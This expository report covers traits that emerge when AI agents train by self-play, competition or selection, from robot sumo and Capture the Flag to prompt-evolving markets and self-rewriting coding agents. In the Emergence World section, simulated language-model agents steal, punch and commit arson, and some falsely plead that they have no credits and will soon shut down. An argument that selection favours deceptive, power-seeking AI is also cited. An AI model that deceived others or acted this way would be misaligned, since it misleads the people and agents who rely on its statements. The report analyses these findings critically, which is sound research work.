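# Emergent traits in populations of AI agents trained by competition or self-play

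## What it means to train a population of agents

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Developers can train an agent alone on a fixed task, or train many agents together so that each agent's success depends on what the others do. Agents that train against one another, or against copies of themselves, often learn behaviors their developers didn't specify. Simulated wrestlers have learned to duck and fake, and other agents have learned to use tools, work in teams, fight over resources or lie.

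Two theories help explain why traits emerge in populations of AI agents. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, describes how a single agent changes with experience, while evolutionary biology describes how a population changes when some members leave more copies than others. A population of AI agents can change in either way or both at once, and failing to separate the two causes much confusion.

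### Agents, rewards and self-play

Some agents are neural networks that take in numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and output movements. Others are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, combined with written instructions called a system prompt. Two of these agents can share one model and differ only in their instructions. The rule any agent uses to turn observations into actions is called its policy.

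Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard loop. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation and draws an action from its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses what earns reward and the agent finds out how to earn it, so the agent can learn many behaviours the designer did not foresee.

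When several agents learn at the same time, each one is part of the others' environment, so its task keeps changing as they improve.

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. The simplest form uses only the latest copy as the opponent. Many methods also use older copies, because an agent that has adapted to one opponent may lose to others. Suppose training has saved 100 versions and is now producing the 101st. Fictitious self-play draws each of the 100 as an opponent with equal probability. A variant called δ-uniform self-play drops the oldest versions. With δ at 0.5, the new version plays only versions 50 to 100, and with δ at 1 it plays only the latest.

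Agents can also train against opponents that are not copies of themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, extends self-play to training against a population of different policies, which also suits games with more than two players and games where one side's gain is not the other's loss. The overview calls this population-based training. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses the same name for a method that also replaces weak agents with altered versions of existing ones. This replacement adds selection to a process that would otherwise only give agents more varied opponents.

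### Traits, and when to call one emergent

A trait is a measurable tendency of an agent or a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the idea exact. Take any pair of an input *x* and an output *a*, and let a scoring function *s*(*x*, *a*) assign it a number for how much of the trait it shows. The trait level is then the average score, weighted by how probable each pair is:

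*T* = Σ Pr(*x*, *a*) *s*(*x*, *a*)

One trait they measure is sycophancy, the habit of deferring to the user. They take how often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the user's hint names that answer, and subtract how often it picks the same answer when the hint names a different wrong one. If the rates were 40% and 10%, the sycophancy level would be 30 percentage points. The definition doesn't require the trait to be part of the reward, and in their experiment the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

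In this report, a trait is emergent if it can be measured and neither the reward nor the instructions specify it. It need not be surprising or bad. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes sumo matches between simulated humanoid robots. Early in training, the robots earned reward for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring. The researchers gradually reduced that reward to zero, leaving only a reward for pushing the opponent out of the ring. Standing upright is not an emergent trait of these robots, because it was rewarded early in training. They also learned to duck and fake, which are emergent traits because the reward never specified them.

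The line is harder to draw for language models. Their instructions are ordinary prose, and prose can hint.

### The conditions for selection

A population can change even if none of its members learns anything. In what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

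- Variation: individuals differ in form or behaviour.
- Unequal copying: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed that little else is needed. Offspring must resemble their parents, but the argument specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on culturally as well as genetically. Resources need not be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

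In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a population of programs that also meets these conditions. Twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each problem combined products of five-digit numbers. In the version that rewarded accuracy, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency, received 100 for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one, so three mistakes in a row bankrupted a new agent. Bankrupt agents left the population. To replace each one, the experimenters picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and the language model rewrote that parent's system prompt "with variation" to create the new agent.

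Here the agents vary because their prompts differ, and they inherit traits because each newcomer's prompt is rewritten from its parent's. Some prompts are copied more than others because agents can go bankrupt and profitable ones are chosen as parents. Over ten runs, mean accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Learning by individual agents could not have caused this rise, because the agents had no memory, got no feedback and were never told the payment rule.

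The experimenters also ran a control that kept variation and heredity but removed selection by randomly choosing which two agents to discard and which to use as parents each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting alone may tend to produce prompts that improve arithmetic. The difference between 67% and the 94% reached with selection was significant and can be attributed to selection.

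Neural networks in a population vary in their internal parameters or training settings, which are passed on to their copies. The replicator equation describes how fast a successful variant spreads, with a strategy gaining share when it earns more than the population average. Selection can also happen without an experimenter directing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that developers and users may exert selection pressure on AI agents when they replace systems based on performance after release. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour agents that deceive and gain power. The arithmetic market cannot show whether this forecast is right.

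### Learning, copying and interaction

The sumo robots and the arithmetic agents both ended up with traits they had lacked at the start, but in different ways. Each robot's policy changed through practice, whereas no individual in the market improved. The market's population got better because the agents that were bad at arithmetic went bankrupt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) draws a related distinction between Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants of a model or agent, and Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit what earlier ones learned. Population-based training of neural networks is Lamarckian in this sense because the agents practise first and the method then copies what they learned.

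Both routes have a long history. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s improved by playing itself, and Zhang and colleagues trace the simplest form of self-play to it. Copying became established around 1990 with Thomas Ray's Tierra, a world of small self-copying programs in which parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying code. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together by having the creatures, which were made of blocks, compete in pairs for possession of a cube. From 2017, self-play was combined with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks as policies, to train superhuman Go players and simulated sumo wrestlers, and in 2019 to train agents that learned to use boxes and ramps as tools in a game of hide-and-seek. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play a donation game over ten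 generations, with the better-performing half surviving each time and passing on advice to newcomers.

Traits can also appear in a third way, without learning or copying, because agents whose policies never change can still behave differently around different agents. In a widely reported example, the US company Emergence AI published simulations in 2026 in which language-model agents committed hundreds of "crimes".

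The evidence is the company's own report, in the form of a blog post and a longer paper. In the paper, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five simulated towns with ten agents each, running for 15 days. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same everywhere, and only the underlying language model differed. Agents could walk between more than 40 locations, call on more than 120 tools, keep diaries and vote on laws. Their energy ran down constantly, recharging cost credits, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. A crime was a successful punch, theft or arson. The post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these totals:

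| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The figures are less reliable than they appear, because the paper's breakdown by agent for the mixed town adds up to 237 violations, not 352.

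Akkil and colleagues describe no training step, so the models were the same at the end of the run as at the start. No agents were copied either. The rules let agents create new ones by vote, but no new agent appeared in any town. Agents did die, and deaths alone can shift a population's average. Crime in the mixed town, for instance, levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the blog post. Those deaths seem enough to explain the change, though the paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the group had developed some restraint. Even with these deaths, there is no heredity without offspring, so the population does not meet Lewontin's conditions.

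The agents did adapt in a sense, because they kept records of past events and relationships that were fed back into their prompts. An agent on day ten was therefore responding to a history it lacked on day one, although the underlying model had not changed.

The clearest evidence that other agents affected an agent's behaviour comes from Kade, an agent running on Claude. In the all-Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, it made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had twice burned down Kade's home. The difference in rates is weak evidence on its own, because at the mixed-town rate, a run of 1,826 actions would contain no violations about a quarter of the time. The target and timing of the violations are better evidence that the other agents influenced Kade.

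The paper puts more emphasis on Grok, whose agents broke rules in 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. It attributes the drop to the mixed town's better-behaved majority. But some of the drop may be due to the roles the Grok agents were given. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three particular roles, while the all-Grok figure averages over all ten roles. One of those was a "conflict mediator" whose role description recommended physical confrontations and who was in the first recorded fight.

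That role description also affects whether the crimes count as emergent. The prompts called violence criminal and theft illegal, but they also listed punching among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", explained how to steal, and presented arson as an option for any character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Agents that did these things were breaking a rule in a way the prompts had suggested.

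Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read the results. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reported that the company builds agent systems for businesses, and that its co-founder Satya Nitta used the study to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits. The company markets a similar product on its page *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*. It does, however, disclaim any causal conclusion about the models. It ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad pattern, but the published numbers come from one run per town. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Adrian Kosowski of the AI company Pathway named "overinterpreting single runs" as the danger with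 tests of this kind.

The all-Claude town, which had no crime, produced a better candidate for an emergent trait. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the ledger of credits and found 18 cases there, more than in any other town, of an agent pleading that it had no credits and would soon shut down while it still had unspent credits. None of the role descriptions suggested this. Each message counts as a case, so one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five, and there were at most about six separate episodes.

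## How selection among agents differs from optimising one agent

When a developer trains one agent on a fixed task, the goal is to increase a single quantity, J(θ), the total reward the agent can expect when its network has parameters θ. Training repeatedly estimates which small change to θ would raise J fastest and makes that change. The search can stall on a mediocre solution, but the function J stays the same throughout. A policy that scores 80 today will score 80 next month, so the developer can compare any two versions by their scores, and the higher score belongs to the better agent.

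Selection among agents has no built-in quantity that it always improves. Whether copying some agents more than others leads to improvement on any fixed scale depends on where the payoffs come from.

### The replicator equation

The standard description of selection in a large population is the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*))

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its fitness, which in a game is its expected payoff. The average payoff across the population is *f̄*(*x*) = Σ *x*ⱼ*f*ⱼ(*x*). A strategy gains share when its payoff is above the average and loses share when it is below. For example, a strategy with a 5% share and a payoff 1 above the average gains share at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. Only the difference from the average matters, so a mediocre strategy spreads if the average payoff is even lower.

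Suppose first that each strategy's payoff is constant. The average payoff then rises at a rate of Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)², which is the variance of payoffs in the population (a special case of the Price equation, discussed later). Variance is never negative, so selection keeps raising the average until only the best strategy present is left, or stops earlier if the population runs out of variety. The arithmetic market described earlier comes close to this case, because whether one agent answers a multiplication problem correctly doesn't depend on the other agents' answers.

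The payoff *f*ᵢ(*x*) usually changes with *x*, the make-up of the whole population, because a strategy's success can depend on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists call this frequency dependence. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue that it undermines the familiar picture of evolution as a climb up a fitness landscape. Payoffs change as the population changes, and only narrow classes of games reduce to the optimisation of one function. Some biologists speak of a fitness "seascape" instead.

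Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that when several learning agents each follow the gradient of their own payoff, their combined movement need not be the gradient of any single function, which is why self-play can cycle.

### Hawks and doves

The Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to biology in the 1970s, shows that selection can produce a result far from what a designer would choose. Two animals compete for a prize. A dove shares the prize with another dove and gives it up to a hawk. A hawk always fights, so when two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 6, each hawk's average payoff from that fight is (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

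| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

Let *h* be the share of hawks, and let individuals meet at random. A hawk then earns 4 − 5*h* on average and a dove earns 2 − 2*h*. If 1% are hawks, a hawk earns 3.95 and a dove 1.98, so hawks spread. If 90% are hawks, a hawk earns −0.5 and a dove 0.2, so hawks decline. The two payoffs are equal at *h* = 2/3, which is the prize divided by the loss from injury. Selection moves any mixed population to this share, where hawks and doves both earn about 0.67 on average.

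An all-dove population would earn an average payoff of 2. When a share *h* of the population are hawks, the average is 2 − 3*h*², so every additional hawk lowers it. As hawks spread from 1% to two thirds of the population, selection favours the better-paid strategy at every moment, yet the average falls by two thirds. Selection is working normally here, because it responds to the difference between hawk and dove payoffs, not to the average.

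A designer maximising the average would choose doves, but would then have to keep hawks out, because the first hawk to appear among doves earns 4 while each dove earns 2. In evolutionary game theory, the all-dove population is not evolutionarily stable, because rare mutants can invade it. Garrido-Merchán applies the idea to machine learning, where a pool of policies is stable if no newly trained challenger can spread when added in small numbers.

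The mix of hawks and doves depends on the payoff that training follows, not on whether it involves one agent or a population. If one policy plays both sides and the designer rewards it for the average payoff, 2 − 3*h*², training will push it towards zero hawks, where that average is highest. Ordinary self-play instead rewards each side for its own winnings. Using a version of this game with that kind of reward, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) found in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that a single simple learner settles on the same mixture of hawk and dove that selection reaches in a population.

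### When every copy faces the same risk

Hawks and doves affect each other's payoffs, but selection can also differ from single-agent optimisation when copies never interact, provided that the same chance events affect them all. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models this for organisms, and *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to AI agents that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct.

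In each generation of agents, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Suppose it rewards the task action 70% of the time and the conduct action 30%. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies with the same policy, and the rest leave none.

A single copy does best by always taking the task action, which succeeds in 70% of generations. If every copy in a lineage does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead, which happens after 3.3 generations on average.

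Now let a share *f* of the lineage take the task action. The lineage multiplies by *mf* in a generation that rewards the task and by *m*(1 − *f*) in one that rewards conduct. Because these factors multiply over time, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

*g*(*f*) = ln *m* + 0.7 ln *f* + 0.3 ln(1 − *f*)

The maximum lies where 0.7/*f* = 0.3/(1 − *f*), so at *f* = 0.7. The lineage grows fastest when it takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, which psychologists call probability matching. The formula gives these values when each successful copy leaves two:

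| Share taking the task action | One copy's chance of success | Long-run growth of the lineage per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 58% | +8.6% |
| 90% | 66% | −6.9% |
| 100% | 70% | extinct |

Each step down the table improves the odds for an individual copy. Beyond 70% it harms the lineage.

Even judging policies by the expected size of their lineages can favour one that almost certainly dies out. A lineage that always takes the task action has an expected size that grows by 40% per generation, against 16% for the matching lineage. But after ten generations about 97% of the always-task lineages are extinct, and the high expected size comes from the other 3%, which have grown 1,024-fold.

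This result depends on all copies facing the same state. If each copy's state were drawn independently, bad luck would average out within every generation, and always taking the likelier action would be best for the lineage too. The optimum shifts gradually between these two cases. If all copies share a state in half of the generations and have independent states in the rest, the best share for the task action is about 80%.

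Copies of one AI model tend to fail together, and Brennan and colleagues describe matching behaviour to reward frequency as a hedge against that. Their model also implies that in a sandbox that rewards only task completion, the lineage that always takes the task action grows fastest. If that lineage then enters a setting that sometimes rewards conduct instead, it dies out the first time this happens. This extinction is harsher than anything a real developer faces, because a company can restore a discarded AI model from a backup. The exact match between behaviour and reward frequency also depends on all-or-nothing copying, and Brennan and colleagues show that the optimal split can change without it. A more robust conclusion is that variety among copies helps when they share risk, by an amount that depends on how much of the risk they share and how much harm a wrong choice does.

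### Population-based training

Machine-learning researchers use selection deliberately, and usually combine it with learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known method at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their aim was practical. Training a neural network depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which fixes how large a step each update takes. Good values are hard to guess and may change during a run. The method therefore trains many networks in parallel, each with its own settings, and repeats four steps:

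1. Train. Each network learns by ordinary gradient steps under its current settings.
2. Compare. The method scores each network on the measure the developers care about.
3. Copy. A network that is doing badly discards its own parameters and settings and takes over those of a better one.
4. Alter. The method randomly changes the copied settings, and training resumes from there.

The networks don't need to train in sync. Each one is compared with the rest once it has trained long enough for learning to show.

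The score in the second step can differ from the objective in the first. For example, a translation network can learn by gradient descent on one measure while selection uses BLEU, a standard score for translation quality that is hard to optimise by gradient descent. A toy problem in the 2017 paper shows why this helps. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), and two networks start with both parameters at 0.9. One can only improve θ₀ and the other only θ₁, so each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4 on its own. If one network copies the other's parameters, it gains the improvement it couldn't make itself and can then improve the remaining parameter.

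Selection of this kind depends only on present performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes a drawback of this. Good hand-made training schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run and lower it late. Population-based training, which copies whatever scores best at the time, can produce worse networks than these schedules.

#### Capture the Flag

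The best-known demonstration with competing agents came a year later. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. They described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which was published in *Science* in 2019. Two teams start at opposite ends of a map, and the team that carries home more enemy flags in five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Each game used a new computer-generated map, and the agents saw only the pixels on their screen and the points they earned.

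DeepMind trained 30 agents together in two-against-two games. A matchmaking rule tended to put agents of similar skill in the same game, so that outcomes were uncertain enough to learn from.

Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because winning was too rare a signal. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag. The researchers gave each agent its own table of weights for 13 such events, which converted the points into an internal reward. Reinforcement learning then improved each agent's play as measured by that reward.

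The reward tables were subject to selection. From time to time, the program used Elo ratings, as in chess, to estimate which of two agents in the population would win. If the estimate crossed a threshold, given as 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward table and settings. Each inherited weight or setting then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Each agent therefore learned to maximise its internal reward but was selected for winning.

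Early in the 450,000 games of training, the agents' reward tables gave a large weight to picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. The agents also developed tactics that no one had specified. They learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, then mostly stopped. Defence of the home base became common towards the end, as the penalty for losing flags grew, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the new weights caused it.

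To test the trained agents, the researchers recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and held five tournaments of eight players. Each person played seven games on new maps, in randomly formed teams of people and agents. Players didn't know which type of agent was playing and couldn't talk to each other. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of trained agents. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5% of the time.

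The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for people. These advantages don't fully explain their success, because the agents still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to human levels. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, 2019) also reports high performance from agents trained with reaction times comparable to those of human players.

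Two professional game testers looked for weaknesses in the agents. After six hours on one fixed map, they had worked out the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time even after twelve hours of practice.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from selection. An agent trained by self-play on the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players, but it lacked the population, the evolved rewards and part of the network design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues also tested partial versions and found that the full combination performed best, which is evidence that selection contributed along with the other components. The limits they list for the method include the difficulty of keeping the population diverse and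 the greediness of the copying step.

### Copying prompts and code

Copying the parameters of a large language model thousands of times would be expensive, and it's often unnecessary because developers can leave the model unchanged and copy the prompt or code around it. In the arithmetic market, they copied the system prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and copies an agent's program code.

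Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes out. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools: one for running commands and one for editing files. Each new agent comes about as follows:

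- The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
- The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
- The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

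The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed the same. Only the tools, the instructions and the order of work could evolve. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that ask an agent to change existing software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing candidate solutions.

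Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system without each of its two distinctive parts in turn. In one version, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not feed back into the next round. The other version had no archive, and each agent built only on the most recent one. Both did worse than the full system. The second comparison is directly relevant to selection because an archive preserves mediocre agents whose features prove useful many rounds later, whereas population-based training overwrites them.

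The Darwin Gödel Machine has a population, inheritance and selection, but it evaluates agents on fixed tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, which do not get harder as other agents improve. The only frequency dependence is a rule the designers added, which makes an agent less likely to have more offspring if it already has many. In this respect the system is closer to a search for one good agent than to a hawk-dove game.

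Later systems have changed what gets selected. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a collective score for an agent's descendants, so it can favour an unimpressive agent whose descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also modify their procedure for making modifications. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not modify the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

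### Where learning and selection coincide

Under some conditions, learning and selection follow the same equation. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved this for a simple learner that never copies anything.

The learner keeps a probability for each action. When it plays an action and receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, it raises that action's probability *p* by α*u*(1 − *p*), where α is a small step size, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. For example, suppose two actions pay 0.8 and 0.4, their starting probabilities are equal, and α = 0.1. If the learner plays the better action, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If the learner plays the worse one, the better action's probability falls to 0.48. Each case is equally likely, so the better action's probability after one step is 0.51 on average.

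The replicator equation predicts the same change. The better action has a share of 0.5 and earns 0.2 more than the average payoff of 0.6, so its share grows at a rate of 0.1. Multiplying this rate by the step size gives a change of 0.01. The agreement holds for any number of actions. An action gains probability in one learner's policy just as a strategy gains share in a population, in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

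The theorem, as Garrido-Merchán states it, applies only over a fixed stretch of time and as the learner's step size shrinks to zero. With larger steps, chance can take the learner off the path given by the replicator equation. Other learning rules match the equation with added terms. In Q-learning, where an agent estimates the value of each action and chooses better ones more often, the added term pushes the policy back towards trying every action equally. This exploration plays the same role as mutation in a population. The match is exact for a version of Q-learning that updates all the estimates at once and approximate for the usual one. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that most of this work concerns one-shot games, in which actions bring payoffs but leave the situation unchanged. In Capture the Flag, actions change the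 situation.

Policy gradient, the family of methods behind most modern reinforcement learning, is more loosely connected to the replicator equation. Bouteiller and colleagues derive the update for an agent that stores a preference score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. They find that the replicator formula governs the scores rather than the probabilities. The conversion slows learning when a probability is close to 0 or 1. With two actions, one of which has a probability of 1%, the probability changes about 50 times more slowly than it would under the replicator equation. An agent that has nearly abandoned an action is therefore slow to take it up again, even when that action would now earn more reward.

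*Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2026) simulates 200,000 learners that meet at random and adjust their policies after each meeting. No agent copies another, and none dies. In the Hawk-Dove runs, which an earlier version of the paper describes in detail, the population's average behaviour settled at the mixture that selection would produce. But hardly any individual behaved like the average. Most became nearly pure hawks or nearly pure doves, whereas a single agent trained by self-play mixed the two. One likely reason is that both strategies have equal expected payoffs at the equilibrium, so nothing pushes a specialist back towards mixing, and slow learning near the extremes keeps it specialised.

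This difference matters to anyone who tests agents one at a time. A single encounter with a randomly chosen agent can't show whether the population consists of specialists or of identical agents that each mix strategies. Telling the two populations apart requires meeting the same agent more than once.

Bouteiller and colleagues note that their averages also depend on random matching. If each agent always played the same opponent, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks however harmful injuries were.

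Between learners that never copy and copies that never learn lies a third arrangement, in which agents learn by copying one another. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, model simple robots that each follow a policy and remember how well it has worked. When two robots meet, one becomes the teacher and the other overwrites its own policy with the teacher's. The robot with the higher reward *R*₁ becomes the teacher with probability

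½ (1 + tanh[α(*R*₁ − *R*₂)])

where α now measures how sharply the robots distinguish good results from bad. Small random changes keep the policies varied, and Jung and colleagues find that this variety is essential to learning. They connect the model to the replicator equation and also to the Moran model, a standard description of selection in a population of limited size.

### What the shared equation leaves out

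Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, acknowledge that reinforcement learning and natural selection can both take the replicator form, but warn against applying results from one to the other. Even if a behaviour spreads by reproduction or imitation, individuals may not be able to learn it from their own experience.

The shares in the equation are probabilities of actions in a single learner, but proportions of whole agents in a population. A learner can make one action more likely in one situation without changing much else about its behaviour. But when a Capture the Flag agent copied a better one, it received the entire network, including any habits that had nothing to do with winning.

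Progress is also harder to measure. If agents play only one another, their average win rate is 50% however good they become. To address this, DeepMind included scripted bots in its evaluation games and fixed one bot's rating at 1,000. The difficulty comes from measuring agents against opponents that are also improving, which can happen with a single agent in self-play too. It doesn't arise for the population in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has a fixed target.

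In a finite population, a better strategy can die out by chance. The replicator equation leaves this out because it treats the population as infinitely large, so a superior strategy always spreads, however rare it is at first. In a population of 30 agents that copy one another in random pairs, as in the model by Jung and colleagues but without mutation or changing rewards, one agent might find a better policy that prevails in 55% of its encounters with the old one. A standard random-walk calculation shows that the better policy still dies out about 82% of the time, nearly always while only a few agents have it. Repeated runs of the same experiment can therefore produce different traits through early luck alone.

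Chance also affects learners, because they estimate payoffs from limited samples. Geng and colleagues find that smaller samples make learners jump sooner from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. But a learner that still explores will try a neglected action again, while a variant lost from a population returns only if an agent reinvents it or the designers restore it from an archive.

Finally, Brennan and Lo stress that their result holds whether or not individuals learn, understand the consequences of their actions or even have a nervous system. The objective a designer wrote into an agent doesn't matter either, because, as Brennan and colleagues put it, selection "acts only on what the agent does". This can make a selected trait hard to recognise from a single agent. An evaluator examining one copy from the fastest-growing lineage in their model would see it choose the less promising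 action 30% of the time, and would probably record this as a fault.

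## How opponents push each other to new skills

The hawk-dove game has only two strategies, so selection can change how common each one is but can't produce a third. In richer games, agents that have a body or can reason in language can find strategies that nobody listed in advance, and each discovery changes what their opponents have to learn next. Researchers call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the agents in effect create one another's curriculum. Biologists call the same pattern an evolutionary arms race.

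An agent training alone on a fixed task eventually has nothing left to learn, as when it has found the best route through a maze. Against an opponent that also learns, no solution stays good for long, so the agent has to keep finding new ones. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, because copies of one agent are rarely badly mismatched. If an agent wins with probability *p*, the variance of a win-or-lose result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the sides are even and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. Results that hardly vary carry little information about which actions helped, so an agent learns almost nothing from a hopeless or trivial match.

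### Robots that wrestle and kick

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) designed the sumo matches described earlier and three other two-player games. In the first, each agent runs for a goal behind the other. In the second, a blocker has to stop a runner from getting past. The third is a penalty shootout. The agents' simulated bodies were human-shaped or four-legged, and an agent usually gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing.

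The sumo robots' early reward for standing up had counterparts in the other games, because a robot that can't stand will almost never win by accident. At time step *t*, the total reward was

*r*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*R*ₜ

where *s*ₜ is this movement reward and *R*ₜ is the result of the match, which is zero until the last step. The weight α shrank to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

In the blocking game, the blocker learned to raise an arm, and the runner eventually learned to duck to get past. Kickers learned to dart from side to side near the ball, and goalkeepers learned to move in response. In one sumo run, a robot learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring, though other runs produced different tactics. The goalkeeping was only partly emergent, because a keeper that made a save earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another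 500 for ending on its feet. The researchers added these rewards because they made the defending look more realistic.

To check that competition had produced the skills, Bansal and colleagues also trained robots that earned the movement reward throughout training. In sumo, these robots just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. Robots trained mostly on match results beat these robots by a clear margin.

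More recent work trains movement and strategy separately. The humanoid boxers in *RoboStriker* (2026) start with a repertoire of pretrained movements, then learn through competition how to use them against an opponent.

### From ball chasing to passing

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) asked whether competition between teams would teach teammates to cooperate. They trained 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and kicked by spinning. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each training match used four players drawn at random from the population, so no agent could rely on having a familiar partner.

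As in Capture the Flag, the method copied agents that won more often and evolved the weights of each agent's internal reward. That reward covered goals, moving towards the ball, and sending the ball towards the opponents' goal, but not passing. At first the agents pursued these rewards directly, and teammates crowded around the ball. Later the weight on moving towards the ball shrank relative to the others, and the players spread out.

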